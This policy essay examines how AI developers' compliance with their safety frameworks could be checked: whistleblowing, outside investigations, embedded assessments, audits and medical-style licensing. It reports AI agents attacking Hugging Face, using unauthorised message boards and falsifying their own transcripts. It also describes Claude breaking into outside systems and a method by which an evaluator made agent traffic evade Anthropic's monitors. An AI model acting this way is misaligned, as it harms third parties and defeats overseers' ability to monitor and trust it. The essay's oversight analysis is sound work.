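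Research on corporate fraud gives some idea of how often insiders expose wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied who brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the cases that the company did not disclose itself, employees exposed about 17%, more than the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. Journalists, industry regulators and auditors also exposed a fair number, and no single group dominated.

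The study includes only frauds that somebody discovered, so it cannot show how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet, or what share of all frauds employees would expose under better laws. Employees might matter more for exposing misconduct at AI companies than at the companies in the study, since few outsiders can inspect an unreleased model.

Financial rewards seem to encourage whistleblowing. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers from fraud, employees exposed about 41% of fraud cases, against 14% in other industries. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that rewards caused the gap. A later study by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) compared American courts that treated whistleblowers more or less generously under the False Claims Act, the law behind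 many of these rewards. Where financial incentives were stronger, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits and a larger share of the lawsuits settled, which is some evidence that the extra cases were not mostly frivolous.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analyzed more than a million internal reports at American public companies. The records came from NAVEX, which also runs Anthropic's anonymous hotline. An increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlement costs over the next three years.

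The link between more reports and fewer broken rules is a correlation, and it may exist simply because well-run companies both encourage staff to report and break fewer rules. But it is some evidence against treating many reports as a sign of a bad company. An AI developer that received no reports about its safety framework in a year should perhaps consider whether its staff trust the reporting channel.

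### Rewards and retaliation

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. The payments show that insiders have given the SEC useful information, but not how many of the violations would have come out anyway or how many companies behaved better because they feared a tip.

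A reward scheme like the SEC's would be much weaker under SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Even if California waived the SEC's minimum, a 30% share of the largest fine for one violation would be $300,000, compared with the almost $2 million Kokotajlo had put at risk. A reward programme for AI safety would need larger penalties or a separate fund to compensate senior staff for what they might lose.

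Evidence on retaliation is worrying but imprecise. Of the named employee whistleblowers Dyck and colleagues studied, 82% said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. They were involved in prominent fraud cases, so the figure does not describe everyone who calls a hotline. The Ethics and Compliance Initiative, an American research group, surveyed ordinary employees and found that 44% of those who reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation in 2017, and 79% in 2020. Such a large jump in three years suggests that the answers depend heavily on how people understand the question. Surveys also cannot establish whether an employer acted because of the report.

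That uncertainty recurs in individual cases. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider who knows only the timing cannot tell which account is true.

### Leaks, false reports and trade secrets

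Companies reasonably worry that a whistleblower could reveal how to steal a model's weights or defeat its safeguards. That risk justifies secure reporting channels more than it justifies silence. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing the reports with other parts of government. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects people who confidentially disclose trade secrets to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It may not protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, which is another reason to close the gap.

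An investigator often doesn't need the most sensitive details. To establish that Anthropic's classifiers were off, a regulator would need the configuration records and the dates, but not the model's weights or the questions the classifiers block.

False and useless reports take investigators' time. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. A small office for AI complaints would need a quick way to set aside repeated or empty reports, with written reasons so that someone could check it had not discarded a good one. The law should not protect employees who invent a breach, but those who reasonably misread an ambiguous clause have done nothing wrong.

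The hardest case is an employee who has used the official channels and heard nothing. SB 53 does not protect that person for going to the press, however long the Attorney General takes. The European rule protects employees who go to the press after the authorities have failed to act in time. This seems a sensible compromise, because it gives officials the first opportunity to investigate and a reason not to delay.

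## Outside investigators admitted by the company

An AI developer can also respond to an accusation by letting outside investigators examine its records. The company doesn't pay their salaries, and they see evidence that watchdog groups can only guess at. But the terms the company has accepted for their access limit what they can publish.

People use "independent review" for three different jobs. An incident investigation establishes what happened in a particular event. A risk assessment evaluates how dangerous a company's models are and how well its safeguards work. A compliance audit compares what the company did with what its safety framework required. Only an audit directly tests whether the company broke its own policy, though investigations and risk assessments can supply much of the evidence.

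### The inquiry at OpenAI

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the models' behavior. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their investigation in unusual detail.

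OpenAI set the dates the outside investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and the quality of its own investigation.

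OpenAI had said publicly that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they went on compromising its own systems after 13 July, but both fell outside the dates the investigators could examine. OpenAI also chose 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. That makes sense for explaining the attack, but less sense for finding out how long the company had failed to notice its models misbehaving.

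The inquiry therefore could not determine whether OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework. The inquiry's account of what the models did on their own would be useful evidence in the dispute over the Critical threshold, but nobody had asked the investigators to apply that threshold.

It was also narrow by METR's own standards. In late July METR had proposed that investigators of serious incidents be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. It also wanted them to examine how the behaviour arose and whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

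### Three visits instead of one

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts of agents' work that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was.

OpenAI invited the investigators back, but after the second visit they still suspected they had only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked and put the share at roughly 30%. It then used a simple search, which the investigators could verify, to collect a much larger set. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimated covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the agents' main message board. They did not learn until the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified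 entries in their own transcripts.

A report written after the planned two days would have missed this. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the inquiry, which it was not obliged to do. The investigators' main leverage was that they could publish a warning that their evidence was incomplete, which would sway only a company that wants the report to be credible.

The investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth and could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to that model either.

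The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR saw no specific case of Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one. A future inquiry should at least repeat its most important analyses with another developer's model.

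### Redactions and future invitations

METR took no fee, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 worth. Credits are better than a fee because nobody at METR profits from them, though the work still depended on OpenAI's willingness to supply them.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In return, the investigators could tell readers whether important information was missing. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes a gap.

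METR also admitted in a footnote that it was "consciously aware" that its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive claims and conclusions. The report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, so there is no obvious sign that METR softened its main findings. But readers can't see the judgment calls, and the pressure to soften findings would probably be greater if investigators concluded that the company that had let them in had broken its own policy.

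OpenAI published its own report the same day. METR had not seen it in advance and had no mandate to check it. The report left out the exact prompt OpenAI had given the agents, as Forlini (2026) noticed in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing incident reports are not enough to understand what went wrong with an AI agent, and gives users' prompts as an example of information that would help.

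Some critics refused to call the inquiry independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and decide whether to invite METR again. They wanted investigators with the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air crashes.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

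The objection about authority is the strongest of these. Social ties are hard to avoid in a small field, as Sweden's misconduct board found when it looked for experts, and METR has publicly criticized Anthropic despite such ties.

### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's August report. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence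 suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the publication process. However, they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they checked Anthropic's reasoning rather than its systems.

METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI could automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

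An adjudicator would need a finding similar to this one in a dispute over a threshold. But "plausible" would probably not be enough to prove that the threshold was crossed, even by a preponderance of the evidence. It might be enough where the company must rule the capability out.

Outsiders can't easily check METR's judgement, either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR still published its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, but anyone deciding a complaint would need to see the unredacted evidence.

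Outside review has had some effect on Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of the company's February report. In the original, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. The updated version accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

A company preparing for a review can also find problems before the reviewers see anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into outside systems during security tests, and had found three. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, the company noticed a set that its search had missed and found a fourth incident there, which dated from January. Anthropic's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts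 and found no other incidents as serious.

### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get roughly the access an employee has, usually at the company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper led by GovAI researchers, counts the OpenAI inquiry as the second such assessment. The first was in March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents.

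The METR employee found that changing a single setting made the agents' traffic appear to come from another source, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. Another fault left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day. These faults resemble the software flag that switched off Anthropic's weapons filters for contractors. Any of them would be very hard to find from a company's published documents.

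Charnock and colleagues make recommendations on four matters that are important for investigating a breach:

- **Access.** Evaluators should see what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see. If the company refuses a request, it should give a specific reason.
- **Duration.** Evaluators should be there continuously and look more closely after a serious incident. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant.
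- **Disclosure.** Evaluators should publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not a finding that merely makes it look bad.
- **Escalation.** Findings should go to a senior employee responsible for safety, and serious or unresolved ones to the board or another oversight body.

The recommendation on duration would have helped at OpenAI, which disclosed the attack on 21 July but did not agree terms with METR until 29 July. Evaluators already working there could have started investigating at once and would have understood the systems better.

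Charnock and colleagues suggest Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer as the senior employee to whom evaluators escalate concerns. In a complaint, that officer may have approved the release in dispute, and evaluators should then be able to go straight to the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues also recommend telling a government body about particularly serious problems that a company fails to fix, but they expect this to be difficult to arrange while assessments are voluntary.

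Companies have reasons to hesitate before admitting outside investigators. Evaluators may learn trade secrets and later join a competitor, though a mandatory waiting period would reduce that risk. Investigators may also produce evidence that could be used against the company. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a developer that never commissions such a report has none to hand over. There is a risk to the public, too, because evaluators who are continuously present may grow too friendly with the staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators or having coworkers outside the company check their findings.

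In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk staff. He said their role would include verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments", so they would audit compliance as well as assess risk. Sam Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, have expressed only general support.

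Under Amodei's proposal, a company could not redact a finding for being unfavourable, but it could redact commercially sensitive information. That exception is broad and would probably cover much of what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment of its research.

### Auditing compliance with the policy

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Aidan Homewood and colleagues, proposes that an outside party assess whether a company is following its safety framework. It sets out options for who does the review, what information the reviewer uses, how to judge compliance, what to publish, how the findings should affect development and deployment, and when to hold reviews. For each question it describes a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach, so a company could start with the minimalist one.

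Anthropic's yearly procedural review is a fairly modest version, which could catch a late Risk Report but not an inadequate safeguard.

A fuller review would need people with different skills. An auditor can check deadlines and approvals, and an engineer can test whether a safeguard is running. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what a clause meant, so METR's expertise in testing models would not have settled it. A reviewer with legal training could have asked OpenAI before the launch whether the misalignment safeguards depended on long-range autonomy. OpenAI would then have had to commit to an interpretation before it knew the consequences.

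Reviewers also need staff to talk to them. Citing Homewood's paper, Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell an on-site reviewer about concerns they have not raised with management, but may also hold back for psychological, organisational or legal reasons. OpenAI's dismissal of METR's technical contact, whatever the reason, is unlikely to have made its staff more open with reviewers.

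The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes broader audits, in which auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's claims about safety and security and would measure its practices against outside standards. AVERI's four "AI Assurance Levels" indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

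Outside standards would help because a company can comply fully with a safety policy that promises very little. But failing to meet an outside standard is not a breach of the company's own policy, so an audit report should keep the two findings separate. The assurance levels would also discourage a company from presenting a short, restricted visit as proof that nothing is wrong.

It may be hard to find enough auditors. Few organisations are qualified to do this work, and demand will grow as Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

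### What air-crash investigators can do

The NTSB has powers that METR lacked at OpenAI. It can enter an accident site, inspect and copy records, and issue subpoenas that federal courts enforce. It sets the scope of its own investigations and can publish its conclusions without a company's permission.

Under its party system, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) invites the airline, the manufacturer and others with useful technical knowledge to send experts, who help gather facts under the direction of an NTSB investigator. The parties may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them. They can propose findings, but NTSB staff do the analysis and the board adopts the conclusions.

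METR's inquiry was weaker than a crash investigation because OpenAI, the company under investigation, decided what the investigators could reveal, not because OpenAI helped with data and interviews. In a crash investigation, the NTSB is in charge. When Boeing talked to reporters in 2024 about the investigation of a door plug that had blown out of one of its 737 MAX 9 aircraft, the NTSB cut off the company's access to investigative information.

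The National Transportation Safety Board looks for the probable cause of an accident and recommends ways to prevent another. It does not determine blame or legal liability, and litigants cannot use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though they can often use the factual records behind it. These limits are meant to encourage candour. The Federal Aviation Administration, a separate agency, enforces the safety rules against airlines and manufacturers.

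An AI agency on this model would have been well suited to investigating the Hugging Face attack. It could have examined the months before the attack, OpenAI's failure to notice it, and the evidence Hugging Face held. But it would not have ruled on whether OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework, so someone else would still have had to decide that. It would also have had little reason to look at xAI's dishonesty limit, because no accident had happened.

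### What a contract can secure

A developer could grant many of these features voluntarily, and the main obstacle is whether it is willing to, but others depend on powers that no developer can grant.

| Feature | What a contract could provide | What only a statute could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Employee-like access to logs, models and staff | Power to compel evidence from an unwilling company, its suppliers and former employees |
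| Scope | A standing right for investigators to choose their own questions after a serious incident | A duty on every large developer to admit them |
| Publication | Editorial control, narrow redactions and no veto | A right to publish that the company cannot bargain away |
| Records | A promise to preserve logs | Public penalties for destroying or falsifying them |
| Candour | A promise not to sue investigators or punish staff who help them | Limits on using the final report in other people's lawsuits |

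The simplest improvement would be for the company to sign the contract with outside investigators before anything goes wrong. An accused company knows which dates and questions could hurt it, and investigators must bargain over them to get access. A standing agreement could also let a third party, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose the investigators and start an inquiry.

Such a contract would still be difficult to enforce. If a company withheld transcripts, METR could complain publicly, leave or sue, but any of these might end the relationship its work depends on. A developer could strengthen its promise by writing the evaluators' access into the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, though it could later revise the framework to remove the promise.

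A contract also binds only the companies that sign it, and those that expect bad findings have the most to gain from refusing. Charnock and colleagues worry that developers that agree to voluntary assessments take on legal and reputational risks, while those that refuse escape scrutiny.

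## Professional discipline, with medicine as the test case

A contract with outside investigators binds only the company that signs it, while professional discipline applies to individuals. A body that controls who may practise a profession can investigate a member and, in serious cases, end their career, whatever the employer wants. Medical regulators have long done this and publish detailed figures, which give some idea of how well a similar system might work for the people who build and release AI models.

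### A complaint in California

Each American state licenses its own doctors through a medical board. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Discipline* lists the penalties, which range from a compulsory training course to the loss of a licence. California's board has eight doctors and seven members of the public, and oversees about 155,000 doctors.

Anyone can complain to the Medical Board of California. Staff first check whether the board has authority over the matter and whether there is enough to investigate. If so, investigators collect medical records, by subpoena if necessary, and interview the doctor. A medical expert reviews any question about the quality of care. The state Attorney General's office prosecutes the case (Moore, Alvarez and Westfall, 2019, *The Medical Board of California's Disciplinary Process*). Details of a complaint stay confidential until the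 state files formal charges, known as an accusation (Medical Board of California, *Complaint Process*).

If the doctor contests the charges, an administrative law judge hears the case and proposes a decision. The Podiatric Medical Board of California, which regulates foot doctors and uses the same complaint unit, can adopt the judge's proposal, reduce the penalty or increase it. Its members must read the whole hearing record before increasing the penalty.

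California requires "clear and convincing evidence to a reasonable certainty". In a leaflet on investigations, the Medical Board of California calls this much stricter than the standard in civil lawsuits and acknowledges that it can make cases hard to prove.

### Why Britain separates the investigator from the judge

The General Medical Council (GMC) keeps the United Kingdom's register of doctors and investigates complaints about them, but it does not decide the most serious cases. When an investigation ends, two case examiners, one a doctor and one a layperson, review the evidence. They can close the case, give advice or a warning, agree restrictions with the doctor, or refer the case to the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service. If they refer it, a tribunal hears both sides and decides what happened and whether the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired. If so, the tribunal can impose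 conditions, suspend the doctor or remove the doctor from the register.

This separation owes much to the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients. In 1976 the GMC had considered his convictions for drug offences and let him go on practising. The public inquiry into his crimes, chaired by the judge Janet Smith, concluded in 2004 that the GMC had been too inclined to protect doctors. It recommended that the GMC stop controlling the panels that judged the doctors it had investigated. The tribunal service, which began work in 2012, runs separately from the GMC's investigators but remains part of the GMC, so the separation is less complete than the inquiry recommended.

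British tribunals used the criminal standard of proof until 2008. They now decide disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, which is the same as the preponderance standard. Evidence too weak to prove a fact in California could therefore be enough in Britain.

Both sides can appeal to a court, and so can the body that oversees the health regulators, as Keystone Law notes. The court decides whether the tribunal's decision was wrong, without rehearing the case. The General Medical Council (GMC) has won about seven in ten of its concluded appeals since 2016, according to its *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026). This may mean that tribunals are sometimes too lenient, or only that the GMC picks its appeals carefully. The government agreed in 2018 to abolish the GMC's right to appeal, but Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reports years of delay to the reforms. The right seems worth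 keeping, because the courts could not correct overly lenient decisions if only the accused could appeal.

### Restrictions before a verdict

Medical regulators can also act before they know whether an allegation is true. In Britain, an interim orders tribunal considers whether letting a doctor keep working without restrictions might endanger patients, harm the doctor or seriously damage public confidence. It makes no finding about the allegation, usually meets in private, and must review its orders regularly, typically every six months. In 2025 these tribunals suspended 55 doctors, imposed conditions on 229 and made no order in 66 cases. California issued 30 interim suspension orders in the year to June 2025, up from 13 the year before.

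Nothing similar happened in any of the six disputes over AI safety frameworks. OpenAI could keep using GPT-5.3-Codex internally while critics argued about whether it had the necessary safeguards. An interim order there would have had to restrict the model, since suspending an engineer would not have made it safer. Regulators might also follow the British tribunals, which impose conditions far more often than suspensions. For example, an order could have limited the model's internal use until an independent reviewer had checked the safeguards. Because the order might be mistaken, and six months is most of a model's commercial life, a review would have to come within days or weeks.

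### How many complaints lead to discipline

The table compares Britain in 2025 with California in the year to June 2025. The California figures come from the Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), except those in the last row, which come from its *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026).

| | California | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 155,303 | 410,566 |
| Complaints received (California) or assessed (UK) | 9,707 | 13,465 |
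| Investigations opened | 1,013 | 997 |
| Formal charges (California) or tribunal hearings (UK) | 239 | 160 |
| Doctors who lost their licence or place on the register | 125, including 88 who surrendered it | 48 erased by a tribunal |

The rows do not follow the same doctors, because many cases take longer than a year. In both places, though, roughly one complaint in ten or fewer leads to an investigation, and very few end a career. The British tribunals also suspended 68 doctors in 2025. California put 131 on probation and also suspended five of them.

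California's complaint unit closed 7,584 complaints in the year, of which 1,586 were outside the board's authority. It found no violation in 1,489 and closed almost as many, 1,439, because the complainant had not responded. Some of those complainants may have had good complaints but given up. In January 2025, halfway through that year, the board opened a unit that offers complainants an interview, and it had conducted 1,331 interviews by the end of June 2026. An AI regulator could avoid part of this problem by pursuing a serious complaint on its own authority if the whistleblower stopped responding.

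Caseloads are also growing quickly. Complaints in California rose by 24% in the following year, to 12,047, and the complaint unit's backlog grew by 72%. The GMC's caseload rose by 25% in 2025, for reasons it does not fully understand. The North Carolina Medical Board opened 3,938 cases, its highest number ever, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

### Ohio and Indiana

An American doctor's chance of losing a licence seems to depend a good deal on the state. *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, a report by Oshel and Steinbrook for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counts actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise, such as revocations, suspensions and restrictions. Ohio's board took 1.82 such actions a year per 1,000 doctors, while neighbouring Indiana's took 0.17. The national average was 0.81, down from 0.92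 in 2019–2021.

Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think that doctors are worse in one state than in another, so they attribute the differences to the boards. That is probably right for a gap as large as the one between Ohio and Indiana. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because the study leaves out probation, which Oshel and Steinbrook consider mostly unenforceable. A board that prefers probation therefore looks more lenient than one that prefers short suspensions. Some boards also report late. Pennsylvania's main board reported 30 serious actions in 2021 and none in 2023, which could reflect a collapse in discipline, a failure to report it, or both.

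An older analysis also found wide variation between states and put the national rate at 1.15 serious actions per 1,000 doctors a year, according to Michigan Medicine's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State*. If each state licensed AI engineers separately, discipline would probably vary in a similar way, and companies could choose where to employ the people who sign off their models.

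### When a hospital acts and the board does not

American hospitals must report to a federal database when they restrict or revoke a doctor's right to practise there for more than 30 days. State boards report their own actions to the same database, so it shows whether a board also disciplined a doctor whom a hospital had disciplined. *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them*, a 2011 report by Levine, Oshel and Wolfe for Public Citizen, found that 5,887 (55%) of the 10,672 doctors with a hospital action between 1990 and 2009 had no action from a state board. These included 220 doctors whom hospitals had disciplined as an immediate threat to health or safety.

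The newer figure is a little better. By the end of 2023, 17,054 doctors had a hospital action, and Oshel and Steinbrook found that 48% of them had never had a board action. Among the 933 whose peers had judged them an immediate threat, the share was 46%. Part of the improvement may only reflect the longer period, which gave boards more time to act.

These figures don't prove that boards wrongly spared half the doctors. In *55% of Censured Docs Face No Licensing Action by State Medical Boards* (Clark, 2011), Humayun Chaudhry, then head of the boards' national federation, explained that some hospital actions do not call for action against a licence, some cases are still pending, and some board actions are confidential. Levine and colleagues accept that not every hospital report should lead to board action, and add that some reports may never reach the right board.

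California's figures support the point about pending cases. Of the 127 reports of hospital discipline that its board received in 2024–25, 85 were still pending at the end of the year. The board had closed 41, and one had led to formal charges. But delay can't explain the oldest cases. Clark describes an Illinois doctor who permanently lost hospital privileges in 1999, had ten malpractice reports between 1992 and 2006, and still faced no state discipline.

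The gap could also be larger than it looks. The study counts a board as having acted if it ever took any action against the doctor, even over something unrelated to the hospital's complaint. Some hospitals also avoid reporting by letting a doctor resign just before an investigation begins. The public version of the database leaves out doctors' names, so outsiders cannot check which explanation applies to which doctor. Still, the figures show that an employer's finding often leads to no visible action by the licensing body, even when the employer considered the doctor dangerous.

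An AI licensing body would depend on employers in the same way, and a developer would have even less reason than a hospital to report the person who approved its latest release. Penalties for failing to report might help. Hospitals in states with strong penalties were 40% more likely to have reported a disciplinary action over five years than hospitals in states with none, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Public Citizen data on hospital laggards deserves second look*.

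### Delay, unequal treatment and harm to doctors

In California, disciplinary cases against doctors that go to the Attorney General take an average of 3.1 years from complaint to outcome. The longest stage is the investigation by the state's specialist unit, which takes about 18 months. According to the MDU, which defends doctors in such cases, British cases take close to two years, and 180 have been open for at least three years. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the General Medical Council (GMC), found that the GMC was handling cases slightly faster but had more old cases still open.

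At California's pace, a complaint made when OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 would have led to a ruling around December 2026. That would be too late to help decide whether to withdraw a model, but the ruling could still keep a dishonest executive from certifying the next one.

Some groups of doctors are more likely than others to face a British tribunal. Black doctors make up 7.3% of the register, but they accounted for 11.5% of case examiners' decisions in 2025 and 13.8% of tribunal outcomes. White doctors make up 44.6% of the register and accounted for 35.6% of tribunal outcomes. Men make up half the register and accounted for 77% of tribunal outcomes.

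The General Medical Council warns that such tables do not account for the type of complaint or who made it. The numbers are also small, since only 22 of the tribunal outcomes concerned Black doctors. But they received 13.8% of erasures and suspensions, the same as their share of all tribunal outcomes. This suggests that the disparity arises mostly before the hearing, when people decide whom to report and the GMC decides whom to investigate. An AI regulator would be sensible to record from the start who complains about whom.

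Investigations also affect doctors who are never disciplined. A Medscape survey found that nearly one in four American doctors had faced a board investigation at least once. Complaints affected how doctors dealt with patients, a little for 38% and a lot for 24%, according to Becker's ASC Review's *25% of physicians have faced a medical board investigation at least once*. The survey relies on doctors' own accounts, and some changes may have been for the better. In AI, engineers who fear discipline might stop writing down their doubts about a model, which would deprive investigators of some of their best evidence.

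### What a computing society can do

Nobody needs a licence to build an AI model. Many computer scientists belong to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society whose code of ethics requires members to be honest and to evaluate computer systems thoroughly, including their risks. A member who knowingly told the public that a disabled safeguard was running would almost certainly violate the code.

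Complaints about members go to the ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics, which can investigate the allegation, hear the member's response and recommend a penalty. The most severe penalty is expulsion, and an expelled engineer could keep the same job. The ACM has no authority over engineers who never joined, and it cannot make OpenAI or Google hand over test logs. The procedure may still be useful for stating publicly what good conduct is, but it would be a poor way to establish whether a company broke its safety framework.

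### Licensing AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes something much closer to medicine. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* argues that AI engineers answer to companies that put profit ahead of safety, that governments lack the speed and expertise to correct this, and that lawsuits have rarely succeeded. Sharma would require engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. The profession would set technical standards for different uses of AI and discipline its own members. The main purpose is prevention, since engineers with professional duties would have a reason to refuse unsafe instructions, and companies could not replace them with people who had no such duties.

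That idea is attractive, particularly for employees who now have only their own conscience and a hotline to rely on. But it does not fit the alleged breaches well, partly because companies make these decisions collectively. Researchers tested GPT-5.3-Codex, an internal advisory group assessed the results, and OpenAI's leaders were responsible for the release. The gap in Anthropic's weapons classifiers came from a software flag that nobody corrected for eleven months. Doctors work in teams too, but medical records usually show who prescribed a drug. A licensing board for AI might find only a series of small oversights by different people, as the Danish research misconduct board did when it examined invented references in a grant application.

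The promises in a safety framework also come from the company. xAI, rather than any individual engineer, told the public that its models would lie less than half the time. If a board had barred one of its engineers from practice, xAI could still have kept Grok Code Fast 1 on the market. A professional code could add personal duties, such as not misreporting test results, which would help with false statements about compliance. Those duties would do little about a late report or a rule that executives rewrote before a release.

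Medical experts can judge competence by comparing a doctor's treatment with what other competent doctors would have done. In California, which relies heavily on this comparison, 136 of the 364 disciplinary outcomes in 2024–25 were for gross negligence or incompetence. AI evaluators have no comparable agreement on how much testing is enough to rule out a dangerous capability. The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 2000, partly because it thought licensing was premature.

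Sharma replies that licensing would push engineers to create the missing standards. It might, over time, but a board that started work next year would have to judge people before those standards existed. It could begin with honesty and record-keeping, which need no scientific consensus. More than 90% of British medical tribunal cases in 2025 involved misconduct, criminal convictions or both, which suggests that much of medical boards' work concerns behaviour rather than skill alone. The figure does not show that they could manage without clinical standards, because misconduct there can include very poor treatment.

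A self-governing profession may also protect its own members. Oshel and Steinbrook want far fewer doctors on medical boards and more members of the public. A board of AI engineers would have the same problem in a much smaller field, and many of its members would have worked for the companies whose staff they were judging.

### Covering only the officers who certify compliance

A narrower scheme would exempt ordinary engineers. The law could require each large developer to name an officer who certifies, before a major release, that the company has followed its safety framework. The certificate would state which clauses applied, how the company interpreted them and what evidence the officer had seen. A regulator would keep a register of these officers and could suspend or remove one after a hearing. American law similarly requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed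 company to personally certify its financial reports.

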